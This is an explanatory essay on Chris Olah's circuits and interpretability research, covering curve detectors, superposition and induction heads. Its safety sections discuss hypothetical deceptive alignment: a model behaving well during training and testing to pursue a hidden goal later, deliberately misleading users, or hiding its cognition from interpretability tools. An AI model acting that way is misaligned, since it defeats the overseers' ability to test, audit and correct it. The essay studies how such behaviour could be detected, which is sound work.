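# Olah's circuits research and the hope of finding hidden goals in neural networks

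## Why Olah wanted to read a network's algorithm

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to use a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out what algorithm it computes. Chris Olah has led much of this work. In March 2020, when he ran the interpretability team at OpenAI, he and his colleagues began publishing a series of studies of image-recognition networks in *Distill*, an online journal he had helped found. He left OpenAI that December to help start Anthropic, another AI company, and turned to language models in 2021. One of his stated reasons for the work is safety. Someone who can read a model's algorithm might find a hidden goal in it, meaning an aim that shapes the model's behaviour but that its developers did not intend and cannot see in ordinary tests.

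### The parts of a network

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer consists of neurons, simple units that each put out one number, the neuron's activation. In the image networks that Olah studied first, a neuron multiplies each activation from the layer before by a weight, adds up the products and a constant *b*, and puts out the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise:

activation = max(0, w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b)

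The earlier neuron excites the later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative. A training procedure called gradient descent, not a person, sets the weights by adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs score well on a large set of examples. The resulting network can sort photographs or translate text, though no programmer knows how to write a program that does these things directly. Olah's curiosity started with this gap between what networks can do and what programmers know how to write, as he explained in *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours.

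*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) described networks in terms of two larger units, features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve or a floppy ear. It can correspond to a single neuron or to a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer. A circuit is a set of features and the connecting weights that together compute something. In InceptionV1, the image classifier that the team studied most, neuron 373 of one layer has a positive weight to neuron 447 of the next, which is useless to know by itself. But neuron 373 responds to wheels and neuron 447 to cars, and the weight is positive only at the bottom of the car neuron's field of view, where a car has its wheels. Once we know the features, we can understand the weight as part of a program that detects cars.

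### From testing to reading

Olah set out the safety argument most fully in a short 2021 text, which he wrote for a call for research by the funder Open Philanthropy. Bergal and Beckstead, who ran the call, posted the text on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

The text divides safety failures into known and unknown problems. Developers can anticipate a known problem or notice it in the model's behaviour, so they can test for it and use human feedback to train it away. An unknown problem is one that nobody thought to test for, and people cannot give feedback on behaviour they have not seen. Even if developers anticipate a failure and train against it until it disappears from the training examples, it may still occur later in a situation that the training never covered.

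The extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to serve a different goal later. Olah used an older name, the "treacherous turn", and quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined developers keeping an AI system in a closed environment and releasing it only if it behaves cooperatively. A sufficiently intelligent system would do best to cooperate until its release, whatever its goals. A test can separate two hypotheses only if they predict different results. If a sound model and a deceptively aligned one would each pass a test 99 times in 100, a pass doesn't change the odds between them, and neither do passes on more tests of the same kind.

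Programmers have never had to rely on testing alone, because they can read the code. They review each other's work and sometimes verify it systematically. Olah compared a network's weights to assembly instructions, the low-level form in which a processor runs a program. Two years later, in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah (2023) explained the comparison in more detail. A compiler turns a programmer's source code into a binary file, whereas training turns a developer's objective directly into weights, so a network has no source code. Features correspond to the program's variables, activations to its state and the network's architecture to the processor. People do reverse-engineer binary files, though it takes great labour. Olah guessed that an interesting network would be harder to reverse-engineer than the Linux kernel, the core of a large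 operating system, but he thought it could still be possible.

He also had some evidence that reading a network can reveal things nobody was looking for. When researchers examined the neurons of CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, they found some for pregnancy, parenthood and mental health, at a time when most work on bias in machine learning dealt with race and gender. About 5% of the model's last layer concerned geography, which Olah told 80,000 Hours he would never have guessed. But these were properties of the input, in a network whose training did not reward concealment, and a goal under deceptive alignment would be harder to find.

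### Deception as a question about internals

One question that the prompt for Bergal and Beckstead recommends to researchers is whether a model is "deliberately deceiving users". Olah left the exact meaning open and suggested two versions. In the weaker version, the model internally represents a statement as false and produces it anyway. In the stronger version, the model also represents another participant in the conversation and aims to persuade them of the falsehood.

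A language model that writes the lines of a lying character in a novel would meet the weaker condition without deceiving the user. To establish the stronger condition, a researcher would have to find the model's representation of its listener, then show that the model chooses its words for their effect on what that listener believes. Even this would miss some hidden goals, because a model could pursue an aim its developers never intended without lying, as long as nobody asked about it.

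Olah illustrated what success might look like with an openly fictional result. Researchers find a subgraph of neurons that is responsible for social reasoning and makes up only 0.1% of the model, and "If the model was deliberately trying to mislead us, it would turn up here." This is appealing because researchers would have much less of the model to read. It would still be a lot of work, since 0.1% of a model with 100 billion weights is 100 million weights, and the largest circuit that anyone had carefully read by then had about 50,000. The quoted sentence also implies that no deception could run through the other 99.9%, and researchers would have to know a fair amount about that part to be sure.

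### What it would mean to understand all of it

In his prompt, Olah offered three definitions of a fully reverse-engineered network. He thought his colleagues had roughly met all three for one small part of InceptionV1, the circuits that detect curves.

One of Olah's three definitions is a proof by induction. The researcher has a theory of what every neuron does. For each neuron, she assumes the theories about the previous layer are correct and shows that the weights then produce the feature she has assigned to this one. The chain starts at the pixels, which need no theory. Olah remarked that the same process could verify certain kinds of safety claim. Of the three definitions, this one is the best suited to showing that a bad goal is absent, because it covers every neuron and holds for inputs that no one has tested. However, a description like "responds to wheels" is approximate, and small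 errors in one layer feed into the next, so a real proof would have to bound them.

Another definition requires a theory that explains every parameter, just as the position of wheels on a car explains the weights between neurons 373 and 447. Ideally the theory would predict weights before anyone looked at them, or predict what happens when someone changes them. This definition also covers the whole network, but explaining why each weight has its value does not yet establish what the network will do on every input, which is what the safety claim is about.

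The remaining test is to rewrite the network by hand from an understanding of how it works, without consulting the original. Someone who writes such a copy knows what she put into it, so she can vouch for the copy. But the original may contain something more, and if she checks by running both on sample inputs, she is relying on testing again. She could use the copy instead of the original. Olah told 80,000 Hours that once researchers understand a piece of a network, they can replace it with a handwritten one.

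No one had met any of these standards for a whole network of interesting size. Researchers came closest with InceptionV1, where they reverse-engineered about 30% of the neurons.

### What the argument takes for granted

Olah discussed the assumptions behind the argument in different places and never set them out as a list. There are four:

1. The network encodes the goal in a form that someone can read, as features and circuits.
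2. People, or their tools, recognise the goal when they come across it.
3. The reading covers enough of the model.
4. All this is feasible for models of the size that companies deploy.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, make it doubtful that a network's algorithm can be read. In an example from Olah's prompt, an auditor who finds that a "female" neuron excites a "nurse" neuron and inhibits a "doctor" neuron has found a bias. But if a "wheel/female/tree" neuron excites a "car/nurse/waterfall" neuron, it is much less clear what she has found. A goal is also a vaguer concept than a wheel. In *Interpretability Dreams* (2023), an informal note on the aims of the research, Olah wanted to rule out "deliberate" failures but admitted that it was very unclear how to capture that notion.

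Early discussions raised difficulties with recognition. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (evhub, 2019), a forum post by the safety researcher Evan Hubinger, gave the first detailed account of Olah's thinking on the subject. Olah expected the concepts inside networks to become crisper as the networks improved, up to roughly human level, and more alien after that. Daniel Filan, commenting on the post, doubted that crisp concepts would be easy to recover, because neuroscientists still struggle to find people's concepts in the wiring of the brain, even though other people understand those concepts easily. The post also says that auditing depends on the AI not actively trying to deceive the interpretability tools, which excludes the case where testing fails. *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*, a reply to Olah's prompt from November 2021, is more hopeful. It grants that models might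 eventually hide their cognition, but argues that this may be extremely hard and that careful observers would probably see it happening.

An auditor can show that a model has a hidden goal by finding one circuit that serves it, but to show that the model has none, she must look everywhere such a circuit could be. In his 2023 talk, Olah said that the kind of claim people most want from safety research is that a model will never deliberately do X in any situation it could be in. Nobody can check every possible situation, but it might be possible to list a network's features. He therefore proposed aiming to show that no feature takes part in the model deliberately doing X, which would require a complete list.

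As a rough calculation, suppose auditors have read 30% of a model's features, and a hidden goal involves five features, any one of which would reveal it. If the features they read were a random sample, they would miss all five about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power). In practice the sample is biased against finding such a goal. Olah suspected that the neurons people can interpret tend to represent common and important features, while networks keep rarer ones in superposition, spread over many neurons. A goal that becomes active only after deployment would probably involve rare features. A partial reading may be all a developer needs if it finds something, but finding nothing is only weak evidence that the model has no hidden goal.

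The largest language models in 2021 had hundreds of billions of weights, millions of times more than the largest circuit anyone had read. Olah pointed to repeated structure as one way to close the gap. Many curve detectors are rotated copies of each other, and this symmetry made their circuits about 50 times simpler, which is encouraging but still leaves a factor of tens of thousands. He also thought it reasonable to have a thousand people work on audits if the stakes were high enough. He was less drawn to using AI to automate the reading, partly for aesthetic reasons and partly because, as he wrote in *Interpretability Dreams*, the auditors would have to trust the model that was helping them.

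### What Olah said the work was for

Most of this is not evident from *Zoom In*, which makes a scientific case for studying circuits and does not mention deception. Olah and colleagues compare their work to the early use of the microscope, which opened up cells as a new object of study. They make three claims that they call speculative. The first is that features are the basic units of networks, the second is that weights connect features into circuits which people can understand, and the third is that similar features and circuits form in different networks. They stress that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights are edited.

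The safety motive predated the essay, however. evhub's account, which Olah called "pretty accurate" in a comment, appeared four months earlier. It puts auditing first among the benefits of interpretability and describes it as a "mulligan", a second try in golf, because developers can inspect a model before release and, if it has learned the wrong thing, discard it and train another. By 2021 Olah was telling 80,000 Hours about models that do the right thing for the wrong reasons, for instance to obtain reward from people rather than to help them. By 2023 he was speaking of "never", and he called that ambition a "north star". Curiosity also remained a motive. He wrote in *Interpretability Dreams* that the beauty inside neural networks would make the research worthwhile even if safety concerns were less pressing.

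In the 2021 interview, Olah said the problem that scared him most was scale. He was "greater than 50% optimistic" about it, though he added that, as the person leading the work, he was probably "slightly delusionally optimistic". He also described what researchers might still achieve if the full ambition failed. They might understand only a slice of the model, enough to tell whether it is being manipulative at a given moment. Failing that, they might catch problems "with some probability", and so get a second try or at least learn how common such problems are. By his 2023 talk, he was more optimistic about scale, and his main worry was superposition. He was "very worried" about it because, as long as some features remain unread, a model can always show behaviour that nobody knew was there. He gave no percentage for the north star itself, but said it had "a significant chance of not working".

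## What was read from the weights of a vision model

InceptionV1, which Google researchers published in 2014, sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. It is a convolutional network, so it applies each neuron's weights at every position in the image, and a neuron that detects wheels can detect them anywhere. The network suited Olah's purpose because people can look at the images that activate a neuron, and because its early layers are only a few steps from the pixels, so a researcher can trace a circuit back to the input. A hidden goal would not obviously help the network classify images, so studying it mainly tests the first assumption of the safety argument, that someone can read a trained network's algorithm at all.

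*Zoom In* makes three claims, about features, circuits and universality. Olah and colleagues acknowledged that some had more support than others, but they deliberately stated all three in a strong form. They were following the example of Theodor Schwann, a biologist who made three claims about cells in 1839, the last of which turned out to be badly wrong.

Olah and his colleagues based their claim about features on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons. This work convinced them that the typical neuron is understandable, though they acknowledged that many researchers disagreed. Their evidence for circuits was a few worked examples, which were much less messy than they had expected. They also claimed universality, meaning that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but called their evidence for it "anecdotal". They had seen two kinds of low-level feature recur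 in several image networks, but had not checked whether the same weights produced them. If universality proved false, circuits research could continue, but researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and learn much of each one from scratch.

### How the network detects curves

The best-understood neurons in InceptionV1 are ten curve detectors in the layer mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, most strongly at a particular orientation. Their main inputs are line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers.

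Consider an early curve detector and a later one that prefer the same orientation. The early detector has an activation at each position in the image, and the later one takes in a patch of five by five positions, so a grid of 25 weights connects them. If *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight in row *i* and column *j*, and *a*ᵢⱼ is the early detector's activation there, then the early detector contributes this to the later one's input:

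contribution = Σᵢⱼ wᵢⱼaᵢⱼ

The large positive weights in the grid form a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore adds up evidence for short pieces of curve, each running in the right direction, at points along a longer curve. If the early detector prefers the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative, so a curve that bends the wrong way inhibits the later neuron. If the two detectors' orientations differ only slightly, the weights are often stronger on the side where the orientations agree better. The pattern rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation.

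This grid is slightly simplified. InceptionV1 connects the two neurons through two successive sets of weights, with a max(0, …) operation between them. Olah and colleagues multiplied the two sets together and ignored the operation.

They gave seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

1. When the researchers adjusted an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, they reliably got a curve.
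2. The ImageNet photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation.
3. The neuron responds to artificial drawings of curves near that orientation, and only weakly to straight lines and sharp corners.
4. As the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started.
5. The weights leading into the neuron amount to an algorithm for detecting curves.
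6. The neurons that use its output detect things made of curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. The researchers could set the weights of a new network by hand and get neurons that behave similarly.

Only the last three involve reading weights. The others are experiments on the neuron's behaviour, several of them borrowed from neuroscience, so even here the evidence did not come from the weights alone.

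For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), Nick Cammarata sorted over 800 images by hand into curves, imperfect curves, curves in an opposing orientation and images with no curve. He did this without seeing how strongly the neuron being tested, one of the ten in the study, had responded to each image. The images that made the neuron fire strongly were reliably curves. But it seldom fires strongly, and many of the images that excited it weakly had no curve that Cammarata could see. When the researchers weighted each activation level by its contribution to the neuron's average output, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total.

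The researchers attributed the remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. When they visualised what had excited the neuron, many of the supposedly unrelated images turned out to contain faint curves, which gives this explanation some support. Still, it has to account for nearly half of the neuron's average output. They concluded that any secondary function would have to be rare, which is reasonable for a study of vision but less reassuring for an auditor. A hidden goal might have a rare trigger, and a sample of ImageNet photographs won't reveal the goal if ImageNet contains no example of that trigger.

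The same study found that barely visible changes to a drawn curve can shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations. "Detects curves" describes the neuron's usual behavior well, but is therefore too loose to predict its output on every image. A proof by induction would also have to account for these shifts.

### A copy with weights set by hand

In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) traced the curve-detection algorithm back through the earlier layers. Edge filters feed rough line detectors, which feed proper line detectors and early curve detectors. These in turn feed the ten curve neurons in mixed3b. The researchers then used this account to fill in the weights of an empty network. They compared the two networks by measuring how the curve neurons in each responded to drawn curves. The copy's neurons approximated the original's across a range of radii and orientations,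 but the copy was less robust to changes in colour and texture.

The philosopher Rabiza (2024), in *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI*, concludes from this resemblance that the researchers had correctly identified the mechanism. The resemblance alone can't establish that, because two programs can produce the same output by different methods. The case is stronger here because the researchers first took the algorithm from the trained weights, then showed that it was enough to reproduce most of the behaviour they were explaining.

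But the trained circuit also contains many smaller weights whose role the researchers did not understand. The copy works on drawn curves without reproducing every one, so these weights may matter little for that task. They may help with colour and texture, or with something nobody tested. A successful copy is good evidence that the original contains the algorithm the researchers describe, but to rule out anything else, an auditor would have to explain the small weights too.

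### Dog heads, and cars among the dog neurons

Later layers combine simple shapes into objects. One circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dog heads. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right, and each inhibits the other. Some neurons in these pathways detect a head joined to a neck, and their weights count the head only if it is on the correct side. Both pathways then excite neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way. Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that gradient descent had found this method rather than a cruder one, such as detecting eyes, fur and a snout anywhere in the picture. When they removed the right-facing detector for a head with a neck, the network misclassified animals facing right, as one would expect from their account. They noted that parts of the head also influence the final detectors by more direct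 routes, so this account is incomplete as well.

Neuron 447, the car detector, responds to windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no comparable car neuron, and the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. The network had already separated cars from dogs one layer earlier, so the mixing cannot result from a failure to tell them apart. The researchers suggested that the network saves neurons this way and can recover both features later as long as cars and dogs seldom appear together.

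A made-up example shows how this could work. Suppose three neurons each respond to one breed of dog, and a car makes all three fire. A poodle produces the activations (1, 0, 0) and a car produces (1, 1, 1). Neurons in the next layer can then compute:

car = max(0, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ − 2)

poodle = max(0, a₁ − a₂ − a₃)

The first formula gives 1 for a car and 0 for any single dog. The second gives 1 for a poodle and 0 for a car or another breed. With similar formulas for the other two breeds, three neurons store four features. But if a poodle stands next to a car, the activations add up to (2, 1, 1), the second formula gives 0, and the network fails to detect the dog. The number of extra features a layer can store grows quickly with its size, because a layer of *n* neurons has only *n* directions at right angles to each other but exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

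Superposition makes neurons polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images made to excite this neuron show whiskers, furry legs or shiny bonnets, with no shared shape.

If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them connects every meaning of the first to every meaning of the second. The researcher cannot examine any of these 25 connections separately. Some may be useful to the network, and others may be side effects that it cancels elsewhere.

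In the car example, the researchers had an easy starting point, a neuron that detected only cars, and they followed its connections into the next layer. A network might instead store a goal in superposition in every layer, with no neuron dedicated to it. An auditor would then see only neurons that appear to do something else.

### Later checks of the same neurons

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, re-examined the network's early layers using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split activations into many features, with only a few active at once. *Curve Detectors* had claimed that curve detectors cover all orientations, but its plots showed gaps, which it attributed partly to "double curve" neurons that respond to two very different orientations. Gorton found additional curve features that fill several of the gaps. One double curve neuron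 split mainly into two ordinary curve features and a leftover double curve feature. The leftover feature shrank when Gorton trained the autoencoder to use fewer features at once, which suggests that it was an artefact of the method.

Gorton calls the work a very early report, and it gives examples rather than a systematic survey. Still, it is evidence that studying a network neuron by neuron can miss features. Researchers had studied these ten neurons more closely than any others in the network, yet there were curve features they could not see by looking at neurons.

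*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Cammarata, revises the picture further. It looks for features that occupy several dimensions, whereas *Zoom In* had defined a feature as a single direction. It reports that the curve detectors all read from one continuous curve manifold, a smooth surface or path within the space of possible activations. On this view, each neuron in the family samples part of the manifold.

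A continuous range of curve orientations would be compatible with the algorithm that the circuits team found, but it would complicate Olah's later plan to list a network's features and show that none of them serves a bad goal. The number of curve features would depend on how finely a researcher divides the range. A single manifold covering the range could replace many entries on the list, which would shorten the work, but the auditor would have to check what happens along all of it.

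Universality now has somewhat better support than in 2020. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines a vision transformer, an image network with a very different architecture from InceptionV1. In the transformer, colour-contrast features combine into a line detector, line detectors into a curve detector, and lines and curves into a detector for more complex curves. Earlier work had found the same sequence in InceptionV1, so the two networks share the steps that build curve detectors as well as the detectors themselves. However, the researchers traced the steps through a simplified replacement for the transformer, and the example again concerns low-level vision. Images of the world are full of edges and curves, so it isn't surprising that different networks learn to detect them. A hidden goal might be peculiar to one model, and then a catalogue of features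 from other models would be of little help.

### From representing something to wanting it

In his 2021 prompt *Interpretability*, Olah offered the analysis of CLIP, an image-and-caption model, as a proof of concept for finding unanticipated concerns. The analysis found neurons for pregnancy, parenthood, mental health, age, religion, physical disability and LGBT status. It also traced a few effects of such neurons. An Asian culture neuron made the phrase "I feel pressured" more probable, and an LGBT neuron made "I feel accepted" more probable.

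A model represents an attribute if some activation in it varies with that attribute. The religion neuron would therefore represent religion even if nothing later in the network used its output. The effect of the LGBT neuron on "I feel accepted" is more worrying because the model uses the representation, and an auditor looking for bias would want to know about it. But this is still a fixed association between two things.

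A model with the kind of goal that matters in deceptive alignment would choose its outputs for their effects, and would choose different outputs when circumstances change so as to reach the same end. To find such a goal in the weights, an auditor would need to identify the part of the network that evaluates possible results and work out which results it favours. Finding a feature for deception wouldn't be enough, because any model trained on a large amount of human writing is likely to represent deception, whether or not it deceives anyone.

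### The gap in size

GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, against about 50,000 for the curve circuit:

175,000,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 3,500,000

If repeated structure made GPT-3 50 times simpler, as symmetry did for the curve circuit, reading it would be equivalent to reading 70,000 curve circuits. If a thousand people shared the work, each would have to read the equivalent of 70.

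The estimate of 70,000 times the work is generous, because it assumes a 50-fold reduction from symmetry beyond what the curve circuit had already gained. If GPT-3 had only as much repetition as the curve circuit, reading it would take 3.5 million times the work. The calculation also treats every parameter as equally hard to read, although curves are among the easiest features to recognise and draw. The known symmetries come from the way objects can turn, change size or change colour in a photograph, and Olah left open whether language models have anything similar.

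## What was found in language models: induction heads

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Most large language models are transformers, whose architecture differs so much from InceptionV1's that Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic needed new methods to interpret them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which Olah co-wrote, started with transformers of one or two layers, compared with 96 in GPT-3.

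### Reading a one-layer model

A transformer stores a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text. This vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which the model looks up in a matrix W_E. Each layer computes something from these vectors and adds the result to them. Elhage and colleagues call the running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix W_U converts the vector at each position into a score for every possible next token, and a higher score means a higher probability.

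Attention layers alternate with MLP layers. An attention layer consists of several attention heads, which copy information between positions, while an MLP layer processes each position separately through a layer of neurons. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of their models because they had much less success understanding them. This is a large omission, since MLP layers hold two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

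The heads in a layer work independently, and each adds its own output to the residual stream. The equation for the whole model therefore multiplies out into a sum, with a separate term for each path from input to output. For a model with one attention layer, the sum is:

T = Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σₕ Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

The factor to the left of each ⊗ describes how information moves between positions, and the factor to the right describes how the vector at a single position is transformed. The first term is the direct path, which bypasses the heads. Its left factor is Id, the identity, which means that no information moves between positions, so this path can use only the current token to predict the next one. It can represent, for example, that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

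Each of the other terms describes one head. Aʰ is the head's attention pattern, a table of weights that set how much information it takes from each earlier position. The head computes this pattern with its QK (query-key) circuit, which scores every pair of current token and earlier token. Its OV (output-value) circuit, W_U W_OVʰ W_E, determines how much an earlier token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token when the head attends to that earlier token.

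In InceptionV1, a weight between two neurons meant little until researchers knew what both neurons detected. Here both circuits relate tokens directly to tokens, so every entry already has a meaning. However, with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single OV table has 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared their understanding of the model to understanding a giant linear regression. The algorithm is no longer a mystery, but its tables have far too many entries for anyone to hold in their head.

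### A fault visible in the weights

The researchers searched these tables for large entries and found what they call skip-trigrams. These are sets of three tokens in which an earlier token and the current one together make a particular next token more likely. Two examples are "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". In both, the head attends from the current token, "in" or "at", back to "keep", and its effect on the next token is a product:

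effect = (attention from current to earlier token) × (effect of earlier token on next token)

Suppose that "in" and "at" each give "keep" an attention weight of 0.5, and that "keep" raises the scores of both "mind" and "bay" by 2. The head then adds 1 to the scores of both "mind" and "bay" after either "keep … in" or "keep … at". This helps it predict "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", but it also makes "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The head cannot avoid this, because neither the attention weight nor the score increase depends on all three tokens.

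Elhage and colleagues call such errors bugs and often found them. They did not measure how much the bugs reduced the model's accuracy, and other parts of a model may partly cancel them. This is a small example of what Olah hoped to get from reading networks. Few people would think to test whether a model gives "keep in bay" too high a probability, but the fault is visible in the weights, and the equation shows why a head of this kind must have it. The fault was easy to recognise because anyone who knows English can tell that the phrase is wrong, whereas no single entry in such a table would look like a goal.

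### How an induction head works

In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads mainly copied tokens. They could copy a token only to places where it was generally likely to occur, regardless of the earlier text. Two-layer models developed a more powerful method, the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the next token will be the one that followed it there.

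Take the text "blue lamp fell blue", for which an induction head predicts "lamp":

1. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before. At position 2, it adds to the residual stream the information that "blue" came before "lamp".
2. In the second layer, the induction head compares the current token, "blue", with this information at each earlier position. It finds a match at position 2.
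3. The head's OV circuit copies the token at position 2 and so raises the score of "lamp".

One layer is not enough. Leaving aside information about position, the attention score between current position *i* and earlier position *j* depends on different tokens in the two cases:

one layer: score = f(tᵢ, tⱼ)

two layers: score = f(tᵢ, tⱼ₋₁)

In a one-layer model, the attention score from "blue" to an earlier "lamp" is the same whether that "lamp" came after "blue" or after "red". This is because the position of "lamp" contains no information about the preceding token until a previous-token head copies it there, and heads in the same layer cannot use each other's output.

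Elhage and colleagues tested this account on repeated sequences of random tokens, where ordinary word statistics are no help, and the induction heads still attended to the right positions. They also checked the weights, where the account predicts that the QK circuit should match tokens with themselves and the OV circuit should make each token raise its own score. Both properties tend to give a matrix positive eigenvalues. The induction heads scored very high on this measure for both circuits, although the researchers warned that it does not strictly prove copying. They later corrected a diagram of the connections between heads because of a bug in their software. The derivation still supports the claim that the rule holds for any two tokens, which no set of tests could establish.

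### From derivation to correlation

Induction heads might also explain in-context learning, a model's improvement at predicting text as it reads more of it, without any change to its weights. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, again including Olah, proposed that these heads account for most in-context learning in transformers of every size. They could not derive this for models with MLP layers, so they built an indirect case. They compared their approach to that of neuroscientists who study how a brain develops or what happens when part of it is injured. They examined 34 models, the largest with 13 billion parameters, and ran more than 50,000 ablations, in which they removed a head and measured what changed.

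They measured in-context learning as the difference between a model's average loss on the 50th token of a text and on the 500th:

in-context learning = L₅₀ − L₅₀₀

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference in loss between positions 50 and 500 rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and then stayed there. At a difference of 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Induction heads formed in the same short period. One-layer models, which cannot form them, showed no comparable rise.

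This could be a coincidence of timing. Olsson and colleagues thought the most compelling alternative was that other mechanisms combining heads from different layers form in the same period. Those mechanisms might then contribute more to in-context learning in large models. The team also had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each large model during training, compared with 200 of each small one, so they were less sure of the shape of the large models' curves.

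To go beyond correlation, they changed the architecture. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token's query vector with a key vector at each earlier position. The researchers mixed each key with the one before it, in a proportion that the model could learn:

new kⱼ = σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁

Here α is a learned number and σ turns it into a fraction between 0 and 1. With this "smeared key", a single layer can match the current token against the token before position *j*. After this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it earlier than before. This is good evidence that matching on the preceding token is enough to cause the sudden rise. But the researchers tested the change only on models with one or two layers, so the result doesn't show what else a larger model might do.

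The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablation. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The researchers did no ablations on the large models. They estimated that the compute needed for a full set of ablations grows with the number of parameters to the power of 1.33, so a model a thousand times larger would need about 10,000 times as much.

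For the large models, Olsson and colleagues offered examples as well as correlations. In the 13-billion-parameter model, they found a head that met their definition of an induction head on random tokens and also helped to translate between English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines that followed the same pattern as the current one, such as a month followed by an animal. They suggested that these heads use the same matching mechanism on more abstract features, but could not confirm this from the weights because of the MLP layers.

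They rated their own evidence as follows:

| Claim about in-context learning | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute some of it | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The evidence is weakest for the models most like those that companies deploy.

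### Which heads matter, and for what

Many researchers use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, in which a model learns a task from a few examples in its prompt. For instance, given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", it should answer "Cairo". Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by the difference in loss because it was more general, and they expected it to be related to few-shot learning on average.

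An induction head cannot solve the Cairo example by literal copying because the answer does not occur in the prompt. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified heads whose outputs together form a function vector, a compact representation of the task. Adding this vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task without useful examples in the prompt. In the language model GPT-J, some of the heads with a large effect did not behave like induction heads on repeated random tokens.

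*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt removed selected heads by replacing their outputs with average values, then measured accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks. Heads that score high as one kind also tend to score fairly high as the other, so removing induction heads can remove some function-vector heads by accident. When they kept the top 2% of function-vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads lowered it much more.

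The difference in loss gave the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million parameters, it depended more on induction heads, although the gap narrowed as the models grew. The 2022 hypothesis therefore holds up better for the difference in loss, which Olsson and colleagues measured, than for few-shot learning. Similarly, if an auditor used ablation to find the parts of a model that serve a goal, the answer could depend on which behaviour she took as a sign of the goal.

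Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads. Induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000, so the researchers speculated that induction heads help models learn function-vector heads. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested whether few-shot learning needs the sudden appearance of induction heads. They trained a billion-parameter model but excluded from the loss every token it could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier matching pair of tokens. This removed 31.7% of the training signal.

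After 5,000 steps, the model could continue a repeated random sequence 13.3% of the time, against 93.7% for an ordinary model. A control model, for which the researchers left out the same number of tokens at random, scored 93.5%, so having less to learn from did not cause the loss of copying. Yet by the end of training, the model that copied poorly averaged 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks that require more than copying, close to the ordinary model's 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the right answer can appear among the examples by chance. When the researchers prevented this, the model that copied poorly scored 22.1%, against 15.1% for the ordinary model.

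This is fairly strong evidence against the idea that a burst of induction heads has to come first. It does not rule out a smaller role for them, because one head with a high matching score remained. The accuracies are also low, and the main results come from a single training run, though a larger 2.8-billion-parameter model showed similar trends. When Şahin and colleagues suppressed copying, the difference in loss did not rise suddenly, which suggests that the jump seen in 2022 mostly reflected models learning to copy.

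Copying may not depend on attention heads alone. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) describes an experiment on eight small models that compared removing the top induction head with removing the MLP block in the same layer. Removing the MLP block reduced copying about as much or more. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, a measure of copying fell by 2.16 without the MLP block and by 1.41 without the head. An ablation can show that copying depends on a head, but not that the head is sufficient for it.

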